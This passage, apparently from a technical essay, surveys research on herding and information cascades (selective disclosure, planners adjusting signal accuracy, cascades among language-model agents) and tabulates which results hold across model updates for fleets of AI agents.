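A better version adds a middle level of people who each see the results of some groups but not others. If one option is much better, they all recognize and use it. If the options are close, luck makes some of them prefer one and some the other, so both get more testing when more is needed. Immorlica and colleagues extend this to further levels, which reduces regret as follows (leaving out constants and logarithms).

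| Number of levels | Regret grows like | With a million choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | *T*^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| 3 | *T*^(4/7) | 2,700 |
| 4 | *T*^(8/15) | 1,600 |
| About log log *T* | *T*^(1/2) | 1,000 |

The groups have to be separate because if everyone can see the same few early people, those people's bad luck can mislead the whole population again. The people within a group also have to choose one after another. Suppose everyone starts out expecting option 1 to pay 0.50, and option 2 really pays 0.55. Someone who has seen ten results from option 2 has a 26% chance of finding an average below 0.50 and trying option 1. If 1,000 people choose option 2 at the same time before anyone sees a result, the chance that their average is below 0.50 is less than one in 1,000. Later people are then unlikely to try option 1, even if it is better. Agents that all start at once could easily get stuck on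 a worse option in this way.

The method also relies on noisy results, because otherwise every group gets the same answer and has no reason to differ. Where agents do follow instructions, telling a few of them to test option 1 is far simpler.

### Steering with better or worse information

A planner can also influence a group through the quality of each member's private evidence, an approach that addresses cascades. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a planner who can pay to make each person's signal more accurate.

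Suppose a cascade has formed in which people are 75% confident that a product is good and private signals are right 70% of the time. If the planner raises the signal's accuracy to 75%, a bad signal cancels the public belief. People in the model follow their signal when the evidence is evenly balanced, so their choices become informative again. When people are very unsure, a planner who cares about buyers pays for a perfect signal if it is cheap enough. When people are somewhat more confident, the planner pays for just enough accuracy to keep their choices informative, and once they are confident enough, the planner stops paying. The best policy can therefore leave a group in a wrong cascade, because correcting it would cost more than it is worth.

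The same control can create a cascade. If people are 65% confident that a product is good and signals are right 70% of the time, a seller can lower the signals' accuracy to slightly below 65%, so that everybody ignores them and buys. In simulations with a bad product, sellers who did this reduced buyers' welfare by 40% to 50%, even though they couldn't lie and buyers knew how accurate the signals were. Language models acting as the planner chose policies similar to the mathematical optimum. Arghal and colleagues had no data on people, so the size of the harm outside their simulations is unknown. But a developer who profits from one tool would have a reason to entrench it this way.

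*Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2025) studies how to delay herding among language-model agents that judge text in sequence. It proves that such agents eventually form a cascade, even if they share a limited number of private observations. To delay the cascade, it proposes that agents reveal their private observations until the shared belief crosses a threshold, and only then follow one another. A central controller can order agents to do this, but independent agents have to be paid.

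### Which results survive an update

The table compares a developer who learns from one version to the next with agents that learn from one another while their weights and instructions stay fixed. "Yes" means the result holds under the condition in the last column.

| Result | Source | Between updates | Across updates | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation can hide evidence and lock in a mistake | Banerjee; Bikhchandani and colleagues | Yes | No | Agents see only choices, but the developer's logs contain their evidence |
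| Large groups that see only choices waste most of their evidence | Huang and colleagues | Yes | No | Agents keep receiving private evidence, and the logs contain it |
| Strong enough private signals ensure that a group learns the truth | Smith and Sørensen | No | No | Copies with identical information have no private signals |
| Greedy learners can abandon the better option for good | Banihashem and colleagues, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Agents and updates both favour whatever looks best, and one option's results reveal too little about the other |
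| Exploration during short visits doesn't add up | Banihashem and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | No | The developer orders enough trials of its own |
| Learners leave testing to others | Keller and colleagues; Manso and Pourbabaee | Yes | No | Agents have separate goals, but the developer counts the whole fleet's reward |
| A few widely seen results can mislead everyone | Bala and Goyal | Yes | No | The developer uses all the results, including those that few agents saw |
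| Sparse links protect a group from early bad luck | Zollman; Rosenstock and colleagues | Yes | No | Agents are greedy and the options are hard to tell apart, but each update reaches everyone |
| Repeated counting of the same evidence creates false confidence | Dasaratha and He; Qiu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Agents or updates treat copied opinions as independent |
| A group that agrees can miss a change in the best option | Acemoglu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | The whole fleet uses one option, and nobody keeps testing the others |
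| Separate random seeds spread agents across the options | Dimakopoulou and Van Roy | Yes | Yes | Agents share a goal, and updates preserve their differences while evidence is scarce |
| Selective disclosure gets greedy agents to explore | Immorlica and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Results are noisy, and updates don't merge the early groups too soon |
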